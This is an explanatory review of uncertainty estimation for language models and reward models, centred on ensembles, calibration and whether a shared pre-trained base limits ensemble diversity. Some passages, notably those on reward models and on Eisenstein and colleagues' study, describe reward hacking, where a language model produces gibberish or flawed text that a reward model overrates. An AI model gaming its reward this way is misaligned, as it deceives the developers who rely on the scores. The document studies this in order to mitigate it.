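# Whether Language Model Pre-training Must Change to Support Uncertainty Estimation

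## The question and the kinds of uncertainty involved

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Uncertainty estimation means producing, with each output, a number that tracks how likely that output is to be wrong. It is an open question whether language models built the standard way contain enough information to do this well, or whether developers would have to change pre-training, the most expensive stage of building them.

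During that stage, called pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and takes less computation. It trains the model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In one task that is important here, people compare pairs of texts, such as two summaries of the same article, and developers fine-tune a copy of the language model to give the preferred text a higher score. The result is a reward model, whose scores developers use to train another language model or to choose among that model's answers.

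In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned many reward models from one pre-trained model and found that disagreement among them predicted their mistakes poorly. They suspected that the shared starting point had made the models too similar. They concluded that pre-training would have to change, for instance by training several language models instead of one, unless someone found estimation methods that worked despite the similarity. If they were right, the remedy would be expensive, since most developers start from a single large pre-trained model.

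### Randomness and ignorance

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a random person will call an ambiguous drawing a rabbit or a duck, and that assigns 50% to each. People may be evenly divided, in which case further training should not change the prediction. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the thing predicted. Alternatively, everyone may see a duck, but the network has had too few similar examples to learn this. The uncertainty is then epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

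Both kinds of uncertainty are common in text. Even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over several colours after "my favourite colour is". If a model's prediction is spread out after "the capital of Burkina Faso is", that mostly means the model has not learned the answer.

The output is 50% either way. Osband and colleagues point out that the difference shows up only in a prediction about two labels at once. Suppose two random people name the drawing. If people really are split, each of the four combinations (rabbit-rabbit, rabbit-duck and so on) should get a probability of 25%. If everybody would give the same answer and the network just doesn't know which, rabbit-rabbit and duck-duck should get 50% each and the mixed pairs should get zero. An ordinary network can't express this difference, because the only way to get a joint prediction from it is to multiply its separate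 predictions. Osband and colleagues proved that a predictor can have a small expected loss on single labels and still, in some decision problem, lead to choices no better than random guessing. A small loss on joint predictions rules that out.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what may change, so the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not fixed. A coin toss is the textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty, yet somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues observe in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025). *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that anyone using the two terms should specify what may change: the amount of data, the input features, or the class of models. For a pre-trained language model, uncertainty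 counts as epistemic if more text, more parameters or different training would remove it.

### Why calibration is not enough

A language model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match observed frequencies. For example, tokens it gives a 70% probability come next about 70% of the time.

Ordinary pre-training already pushes models in this direction. The usual training loss is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) stresses that this is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a predictor gets the best expected score only by outputting the true probabilities. The push seems to work. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports that recalibrating 45 checkpoints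 (saved versions) from public model families lowered log loss by less than 0.34%.

The matter is not settled, because a predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still predict poorly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequencies of words. If "the" makes up 5% of all text, this predictor gives "the" a probability of 5% at every position. It is perfectly calibrated because "the" does appear at 5% of positions. But it also gives "the" a probability of 5% after "the capital of France is", and gives "Paris" almost no probability.

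For a calibrated model, they show, the average entropy of its predictions (entropy being a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is) splits into two parts:

average entropy of predictions = entropy that remains even with perfect use of the context + information in the context that the predictions miss

The missed information is the epistemic part. For the word-frequency predictor, it is everything that context could reveal about the next word, and the predictor's output gives no indication of its size. Calibration guarantees that the left-hand side is about right on average, but it doesn't show how the total divides or which individual predictions a better model would change.

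Calibration also depends on the inputs, and a calibrated model can become miscalibrated when they change. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a 2019 survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, gives a text classification example in which replacing one apparently unimportant word changes a correct verdict of "negative sentiment" to "positive". Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore ask that a model not only be calibrated but also become more uncertain on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data.

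### What disagreement measures

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" proposes the deep ensemble, which averages the output probabilities of several networks trained on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the examples in a different random order. The paper recommends five networks by default. It uses the full dataset for each one because random resamples, which contain only about 63% of the distinct examples, made results worse.

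Many different settings of a network's parameters fit the training data about equally well. These settings should give the same answer where the data determine it, but they can differ elsewhere. An ensemble is a small sample of such settings, so disagreement among its members is a sign of missing knowledge.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, supplied the formula that most later work uses:

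entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Researchers usually read the left-hand side as total uncertainty, the members' average entropy as aleatoric and the remainder as epistemic. With two possible answers, at probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. That comes to 1 bit at 50/50, about 0.47 bits at 90/10 and zero for a certain prediction. Here are four ensembles looking at the rabbit-duck drawing, all with the same averaged prediction of 50%:

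| Members' probability of "rabbit" | Total entropy (bits) | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 60%, half 40% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If every member puts 50% on "rabbit", the ensemble's one bit of uncertainty is all ambiguity. If half put 90% on it and half put 10%, the total is still one bit, but more than half of it is disagreement. Disagreement grows roughly with the square of the gap between members, so it is very small in the 60/40 row. An ensemble whose members differ only slightly will therefore show almost no epistemic uncertainty, and this may be a problem with copies of a single pre-trained model.

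In practice, the split is less clean than the formula suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at flagging out-of-distribution inputs, a task meant for epistemic estimates.

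Arithmetic also limits how much of a small ensemble's uncertainty can show up as disagreement between its members. Suppose four members out of five are certain of "duck" and the fifth puts 1% on "rabbit". The total entropy is about 0.021 bits, and disagreement, the epistemic part, accounts for less than 0.005 of it. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) proves that with two possible answers, no other arrangement of the five members could give disagreement a larger share of that total. When a small ensemble's predictions are very confident, the aleatoric part must therefore be larger than the epistemic part, whatever the true source of the uncertainty. Larger networks tend to be more confident, and in the paper's experiments the epistemic share fell to roughly 20% for the biggest ones, while adding members raised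 it. The arithmetic also applies to text, but the 20% figure may not, because the experiments used only image classifiers.

Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal mistakes they all share. Five copies of the word-frequency predictor, for example, would agree perfectly. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in a different *Position* paper, show that such shared error inflates the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

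### An objection to the whole approach

Ensembles represent ignorance as uncertainty about which parameter values are right, which some researchers think is a mistake. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that very different parameters can produce identical predictions, so uncertainty about the parameters doesn't necessarily mean that more data would make the predictions more certain. People usually want to know how far the entropy of a prediction would fall given unlimited new data. Disagreement among the ensemble's members is an estimate of that reduction, but it can be inaccurate.

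Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extend this point with the example of a user who asks for "a post announcing a new post-doc position" without specifying the length, tone or audience. A clarifying question would remove much of the resulting uncertainty without changing the model's weights.

The objection seems right as a matter of definition. Disagreement can still be useful, since one can check whether it is high where errors are large, which is what matters for the claim about pre-training. If anything, the objection allows for more methods. If epistemic uncertainty is not tied to a distribution over the model's parameters, estimating it need not require many sets of parameters. Osband and colleagues base their own method on this.

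### What the estimates are for

The most demanding use of uncertainty estimates is choosing which examples people should label. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 human comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. Labeling faster can make the labels worse. In an earlier project that gathered 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the model learned mostly to copy the opening sentences of each article. The researchers blamed hurried annotators, who had preferred copied sentences because they were easy to check for accuracy. Active learning aims to use fewer and better labels by asking people only about the examples that the model would learn most from.

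Total uncertainty is the wrong guide for this purpose. If people split evenly over two summaries, one more person's opinion is close to a coin toss and teaches the model little. Houlsby and colleagues describe how an older method that sought high total entropy could fail on classification problems by repeatedly querying the same noisy region. Their formula selects cases where the individual members are confident but contradict each other, which makes the averaged prediction uncertain.

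Uncertainty estimates would also be useful for reward models. When developers train a language model to maximise a reward model's score, the language model can learn to produce gibberish that happens to score highly. Developers commonly counter this by penalising departures from the original pre-trained model, but the penalty also discourages good departures. With a usable estimate of the reward model's epistemic uncertainty, they could instead penalise only the outputs whose scores are doubtful.

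A system that abstains when its answer is likely to be wrong needs only an estimate of total uncertainty, since a wrong answer does the same harm whether chance or ignorance produced it. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, most research on uncertainty in language models has aimed at this. Asking for human review falls in between, because it helps to know whether ignorance or randomness made the output doubtful. A reviewer can supply a fact that the model never learned but can do nothing about real randomness. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues list requests for oversight in situations unlike the training data among the main reasons for estimating epistemic uncertainty.

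A method might therefore be good enough for abstaining and still fail at picking labels, and a verdict on pre-training has to say which use it has in mind. There are four broad ways of getting the estimates:

- Pre-train several models from scratch, each with its own seed (the number that fixes a training run's random choices), and measure how much they disagree. This is the change that Gleave and Irving suggested, and in its plain form it multiplies the cost of pre-training by the number of models.
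- Keep one pre-trained model and attach a module to it, much smaller than the model itself, whose job is to represent uncertainty.
- Use signals that one ordinary model already contains, such as its token probabilities or its internal activations.
- Train a single model with a different objective, one that rewards it for representing what more data would change.

If attached modules or existing signals do the job, pre-training can stay as it is.

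## The 2022 experiment that called for new pre-training

Gleave and Irving wanted to use fewer human labels. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model already takes far fewer comparisons than training from scratch, and active learning had saved labels in other fields, so they combined the two. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this with human feedback for language models. The combination saved no labels, and they explained this result with the claim that pre-training must change to support uncertainty estimation.

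### How they built the ensemble

The base models were three small language models from DeepMind's Gopher family, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The labels came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for which people compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Gleave and Irving used 92,858 of these comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing. Another 2,284 comparisons, of news summaries, served as an out-of-distribution test.

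To make one member of the ensemble, they copied the base model and swapped its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, for a new layer that outputs a single number, the reward. The new layer started from random weights. They then trained the whole network on the human comparisons. If a member gives two summaries the rewards r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

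P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Equal rewards mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

Each member had its own random last layer, but the layers below it started out identical across members. Each comparison had an equal chance of getting a weight of 0 or 2, drawn separately for each member, so a member learned from only about half the comparisons, each counted double.

When trained on the full training set, the reward models agreed with the human labels on about 61% to 65% of the Reddit test comparisons, depending on model size. Earlier reward models trained on the same data had comparable agreement rates.

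### Choosing which comparisons to label

In the active learning experiment, the 417-million-parameter ensemble could request 4,096 labels from the Reddit training set. For each request, the procedure drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one of them. Gleave and Irving tried four ways of picking:

- at random
- the comparison with a prediction closest to 50/50, which has the highest total uncertainty
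- the comparison on which the members' probabilities have the largest variance, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty
- Thompson sampling, which chooses a member at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward

Across five training seeds, no method was significantly better than random choice. This was also true on the news summaries and with a smaller budget of 1,024 labels.

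They suspected that the 50/50 rule failed because of aleatoric uncertainty, which varied widely between pairs of summaries and was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty. Choosing pairs by variance should have avoided this problem. A similar rule had reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks that Paul Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017.

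The failure of Thompson sampling is less informative, because training on comparisons determines only the difference between two rewards for the same post. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to all the rewards for a post does not change the training loss. It is therefore partly arbitrary which of 16 comparisons from different posts has the highest reward.

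### Testing disagreement against known probabilities

Bad uncertainty estimates could explain the result, as could a bad rule for using them to choose comparisons. The comparisons may also have been about equally informative, in which case no rule could do better than choosing at random. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability that people would prefer one summary over another, but each human label records only one person's preference.

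They got around this by replacing the people with a reward model, which they called the oracle, trained on the full set of human comparisons. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn at random from the oracle's probabilities. If the oracle gave a summary 70%, the label favoured that summary 70% of the time. They therefore knew the aleatoric uncertainty exactly, and any difference between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's was error. They measured this difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

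Next they ranked the comparisons twice, once by the members' disagreement and once by the size of the error, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly, and about 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the best result. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variance in error. Larger base models did modestly better. The 0-or-2 weights seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

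A correlation of 0.36 is less poor than it sounds, because even perfect uncertainty estimates would not reach 1. An estimate gives only the likely size of an error, and a prediction with high uncertainty may still turn out right. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this with simulated data in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a paper on machine learning in chemistry. They drew each error from a normal distribution whose width was exactly the stated uncertainty. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was only about 0.55, and it fell to 0.31 when the largest uncertainty was three times the smallest. The oracle removes the noise in the labels, but this random variation in the errors remains.

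Rasmussen and colleagues recommend simulating the correlation that perfect uncertainty estimates would produce and using it as the reference value. Gleave and Irving do not report this value, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the ensemble.

### How the predictions could still be well calibrated

The ensemble's averaged probabilities were well calibrated, even though disagreement among its members predicted its errors poorly. Both can be true because, as with the word-frequency predictor, calibration concerns only averages over groups of predictions. Suppose a reward model gives the first summary a 60% chance in each of 200 comparisons. In 100 of them everybody prefers the first summary, and in the other 100 only 20% of people do. The first summary wins 120 times out of 200, so the model is perfectly calibrated, yet it is off by 40 percentage points on every comparison.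 If all members of an ensemble make this prediction, they never disagree, and their output is the same for both halves of the comparisons.

The percentages come from a medical example in *Beyond calibration*, by Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022). They call the resulting error "grouping loss" and found it in pre-trained language and image models, notably on inputs that differed from the training data.

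### From similar copies to new pre-training

Gleave and Irving's explanation has four steps:

1. Fine-tuning leaves a model close to the base model. It has to, because it saves labels by reusing what the base model has learned.
2. Copies of one base model therefore stay similar to each other.
3. Similar models make the same mistakes, so their disagreement doesn't reveal those mistakes.
4. Developers must therefore change pre-training, or researchers must find methods that can tolerate similar members.

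This implies a trade-off between fine-tuning and active learning as ways to reduce the number of labels needed. Fine-tuning works by staying close to the base model, but active learning needs ensemble members that differ from one another. Gleave and Irving thought this cast doubt on "the dominant paradigm of developing a single large pre-trained model".

The 2022 paper presented its explanation, the shared pre-trained base, as a conjecture. The experiment did not compare the ensemble with one whose members were pre-trained separately, so it could not show whether the shared base was to blame. Eisenstein and colleagues later made that comparison for reward models and found that separate pre-training helped.

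Some evidence already suggested that copies stay similar, mostly from image recognition. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that image models fine-tuned from the same weights end up close together and make similar mistakes, unlike models trained from random weights. In *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020), Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues found that different pre-trained models were a good source of diversity. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) later confirmed that ensembles of image models perform clearly worse when all members come from one pre-trained model than when they come from several. For language models, *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) notes that fine-tuning tends to change the parameters of BERT, an early language model from Google, only slightly. Ensembles of such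 copies usually bring marginal gains.

When the members of any ensemble make the same mistake, their disagreement doesn't reveal it. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) deals with errors that members share because they were trained on the same data, but disagreement would be equally unable to reveal errors inherited from a shared base model.

The assumption that copies of one base model must be alike is doubtful. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar kinds of sentences, all copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0%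 to 66.2%.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that their copies of BERT fell into separate basins, which are regions of low loss in parameter space with higher loss on the straight line between them. On unusual sentences, models in one basin acted as though word order didn't matter, while models in another relied on shortcuts based on syntax. The copies differed only in their random last layer and the order of the data. Gleave and Irving's ensemble members differed at least as much at the start.

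Copies of one model can thus agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Most of Gleave and Irving's tests used Reddit summaries like those in training, where the members of an ensemble with a shared base model are least likely to disagree. But active learning didn't improve their results on news summaries either.

Models that stay near the base model may still be able to differ usefully, at least in principle. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) constructed ensembles of image networks that lay within one basin and performed almost as well as ordinary deep ensembles. The method is impractical because it needs models from other basins as teachers. Without them, the single-basin ensembles fell well short of deep ensembles.

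### Other possible causes

Gleave and Irving studied a single task and acknowledged that random choice might be unusually strong there, but it is strong elsewhere too. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on preferences about harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following. Active selection gave little or no consistent advantage over random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long. Their method picked prompts on which the model's own responses had high entropy, then pairs of responses with a large gap in implied reward. It used no ensemble, so the study doesn't test disagreement, but it does suggest that active learning on preferences can fail for reasons unrelated to similar ensemble members. The 2022 active learning result is therefore weaker evidence about pre-training than the oracle test.

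Noisy labels may also have hidden a small gain. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that labellers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the oracle test, in which Gleave and Irving scored predictions against known probabilities. Noisy training labels make an ensemble less accurate, but good uncertainty estimates should still be higher where the ensemble is less accurate.

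The fixed pool of comparisons is a more serious concern. Gleave and Irving mention that newly written pairs of summaries might have been more informative than any in the pool. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found a different problem with the same Reddit data. They trained an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen 7-billion-parameter model. Picking comparisons by the ensemble's disagreement alone was again no better than picking at random, even with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. The picks were redundant, as only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

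Melo and colleagues then added a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. The new method needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit and 68% fewer on the news summaries. Their tests indicate that the bonus and the disagreement both contributed. This is strong evidence that choosing which comparisons to label doesn't require new pre-training, since it comes from the same dataset and a single base model. But redundancy probably doesn't explain the whole 2022 failure, because Gleave and Irving chose each comparison from 16 random candidates, which limits how often they could pick similar ones.

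The correlation was still rising at 42 members, and Gleave and Irving suggest that an ensemble of thousands might be enough. This seems optimistic. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, a variance computed from 3 members has a standard error as large as the variance. With 42 members, the standard error is about 22% of the variance, so adding more can't make the estimate much more precise. It also can't reveal an error that all members share.

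Finally, nothing in the training kept the ensemble members different from one another. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that different random starts alone did not give satisfactory uncertainty estimates in an ensemble of reward models built on one base model. It added a training term that increases the differences between members. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes another approach, which puts many small networks on top of one language model and penalises each for moving away from its own random starting weights. This helps keep the networks different wherever the data don't force them to agree.

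*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) analyses a related device, the prior function, a random function built into each ensemble member. It proves that, for a linear model, prior functions combined with resampled data can reproduce the ideal uncertainty exactly. Without resampling, they can fail to do so when some inputs are noisier than others, as with summaries. Gleave and Irving resampled their data but did not use prior functions.

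Irving soon co-authored a more positive result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022) found that ensembles built on a single BERT model reduced the number of labels needed on other language tasks.

### The alternatives Gleave and Irving proposed

The main suggestion for pre-training was to train several distinct smaller models instead of one large one. Another was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. If it stays on afterwards, repeated runs of one model give different answers, much as separate models would. But *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that when pre-training passes over the data only once, language models trained without dropout have a lower loss and do better on tests of grammar and, after fine-tuning, on question answering.

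Other suggestions would keep the single base model and reduce the resources each member needs, so that an ensemble could have thousands. A linear hypermodel learns a linear map from random noise to a network's parameters, so every new draw of noise produces another member. One could also fine-tune only the biases, the constants a network adds to its internal sums, and store just those for each member.

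Gleave and Irving's own argument counts against both ideas. If copies are too similar when every parameter can change, copies that share most of their parameters may well be even more similar, and Gleave and Irving expected hypermodels to lack diversity too. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) shows how this can happen with a different lightweight design, in which members share their main weights and differ only in scaling factors. In a test with small image networks, four such members almost never disagreed, even on out-of-distribution images, whereas separately trained networks did disagree.

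## Five separately pre-trained models compared with one model fine-tuned five times

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested how much a shared base model matters. They pre-trained five versions of the company's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run had its own seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of a large web corpus the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pre-trained model five times on the same labelled data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

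They could build two kinds of five-member ensemble from this pool. In a separately pre-trained ensemble, every member had a different pre-training seed. In a shared-base ensemble, all members came from one pre-trained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The three tasks were the Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving had used, replies from a helpful assistant, and news summaries scored for factual consistency with the article.

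### Selecting outputs with five scores

The study was about reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes instead of writing better text. Optimising against a reward model is a harder test of it than scoring a fixed set of examples, because optimisation favours the outputs that the reward model overrates.

Best-of-n selection is the simplest form of optimisation. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The more answers there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets a higher score than its quality justifies. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring text, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

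An ensemble has to combine five scores into one, and the team compared several rules for doing this, including taking the mean, the median or the lowest score. A single extreme score has little effect on the median. Another rule subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, which lowers an output's score when the members' scores differ. Suppose four members give one answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another answer 2.8. The first answer scores higher under the mean, 3 to 2.8. The second scores higher under the median, 2.8 to 2, and under the mean minus the standard deviation, 2.8 to 1.

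These rules make sense only if the members' scores are on a common scale. Training on comparisons doesn't ensure this, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulled the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

### Similar accuracy, different choices

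The 25 models were almost equally accurate on test data like the training data. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The reward models differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 points above an average summary. The improvement was 89% as large when scored by reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, but only 76% as large when scored by those with a different pre-training seed. At 220 million parameters the figures were 94% and 80%, so increasing model size did not close the gap.

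When choosing the best of 64 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter reward models agreed 26% of the time if they had different pre-training seeds and 43% of the time if they shared a base model. Chance agreement would be less than 2%. For the 220-million-parameter models, the figures were 30% and 59%. Models fine-tuned from the same base therefore often disagreed, and on this measure they disagreed more at the largest size. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also reports that ten reward models fine-tuned from a single 2-billion-parameter Gemma model disagreed about the same answers in a public test set.

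Eisenstein and colleagues call this pattern underspecification, meaning that a training procedure reliably produces models that do well on familiar data but doesn't determine how they behave on unfamiliar data. This matters for anyone who uses one reward model to check another. In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained a language model against one reward model and measured its progress with a second, trained on different comparisons. Both reward models started from base models with the same pre-training data, so the check may have understated reward hacking.

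### How much separate pre-training helped

The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the selected output above an ordinary output from the same language model. The table gives win rates for ensembles that used the mean, with 64 candidates for the Reddit summaries and 32 for the assistant's replies.

| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Shared-base ensemble | Separately pre-trained ensemble |
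|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies | 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies | 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies | 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The separately pre-trained ensemble performed best in every row, as Gleave and Irving's conjecture would predict. But the shared-base ensemble also beat single models every time, achieving about 40% of the available improvement on Reddit summaries and between 50% and 70% on assistant replies.

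The judge was trained on the same labels as the reward models, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model, to judge the outputs chosen by the largest reward models. For Reddit summaries, these judgments confirmed the advantage of separate pre-training. For assistant replies, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly, though both beat single models. On the factuality task, which the team tested with reinforcement learning, ensembles helped only a little and the type of ensemble hardly mattered.

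Separate pre-training mattered most when the reward models were small and the optimisation was strong. In reinforcement learning on assistant replies with 220-million-parameter reward models and a weak penalty, the judge's average score was −0.35 for single models, 0.04 for the shared-base ensemble and 1.22 for the separately pre-trained ensemble. With a penalty four times as strong, all three scored between 1.4 and 1.6. The differences were also small for the 3-billion-parameter models. Even with the weakest penalty, the two ensembles scored 2.56 and 2.65, compared with 2.25 for single models.

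These results only partly support Gleave and Irving's suggestion to train several smaller models instead of one large one. On Reddit summaries, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model did as well as five separately pre-trained 770-million-parameter models combined, even though the five have more parameters in total. On assistant replies, the five smaller models did slightly better.

Most of the gains also seem to come from averaging the members' scores, which cancels out some of their individual errors, rather than from uncertainty estimation. If disagreement between members were a good guide to error, subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the mean should have helped. On Reddit summaries at 3 billion parameters, the separately pre-trained ensemble won 90.0% of the time with the plain mean and 89.5% with the standard deviation subtracted. At 220 million parameters, subtracting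 it raised the win rate by one percentage point.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports much the same result from a small test in which five existing reward models were used to pick among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Choosing by the average of all five models' scores gave correct answers slightly more often than using a typical single model, and none of the more elaborate rules reliably did better than the average.

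Eisenstein and colleagues showed that separate pre-training makes a better ensemble of reward models. But they didn't test active learning, and they measured the quality of the chosen outputs, whereas Gleave and Irving's oracle test measured how well disagreement ranked the errors.

### Why the pre-training seed matters

Repeated pre-training is expensive, so researchers could not easily study the effect of the seed until some groups released models from such runs. In 2021, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models pre-trained with different seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 T5 models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds for each of five sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

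The seed makes little difference to scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three 3-billion-parameter models that differed only in seed. Models with such similar scores can still differ greatly in what they will learn from fine-tuning.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, demonstrated this with 278 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In their main experiment, the models trained on synthetic statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The text identified cities only by code numbers, so each model had to work out the map from these statements. The runs differed only in starting weights and data order, and their final losses all fell within a 5%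 band.

Fine-tuning then taught the model to take four cities and output the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from the two regions, and solving it requires an internal map that joins them.

Most models learned the training task well, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new examples of the same kind. On the mixed test, accuracy ranged from 0.07, close to chance, to 0.50. Pre-training loss only weakly predicted which models would do well. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pre-training seed accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy, much more than the fine-tuning seed.

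They traced the difference to the models' internal representations of the cities. Training two poor models to imitate the internal activations of a very good one raised their accuracy on the mixed test to 0.28 and 0.27, while training them to imitate its outputs left them among the least accurate. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates of the cities raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90. Fine-tuning alone could not make up for poor representations. When pre-training had never related the two regions, fine-tuning on the missing relations did not connect them.

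This fits Gleave and Irving's view that fine-tuned copies inherit the limits of their base model. It seems to conflict with McCoy and colleagues' finding that copies of a single BERT model differed widely on unusual sentences, but Yang and Park also found a few models whose copies differed widely. One model that did moderately well on the mixed test scored from 0.09 to 0.31, depending on the fine-tuning seed. The scores of the best and worst models varied little between seeds.

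Separate pre-training would not guarantee a useful ensemble even in this synthetic world. Of the 278 models, 216 scored so low on the mixed test that Yang and Park counted them as not generalising at all. Five models drawn at random have a 28% chance of all coming from this group. Their disagreement could still be a useful warning if they gave different wrong answers, but accuracy figures don't show whether they did.

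There is less evidence from real language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned Pythia models on facts such as which city an invented person lives in and which country that city is in. They then asked the models which country the person lives in, which requires combining the two facts. Across ten pre-training seeds, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, so some of the variation may be due to fine-tuning.

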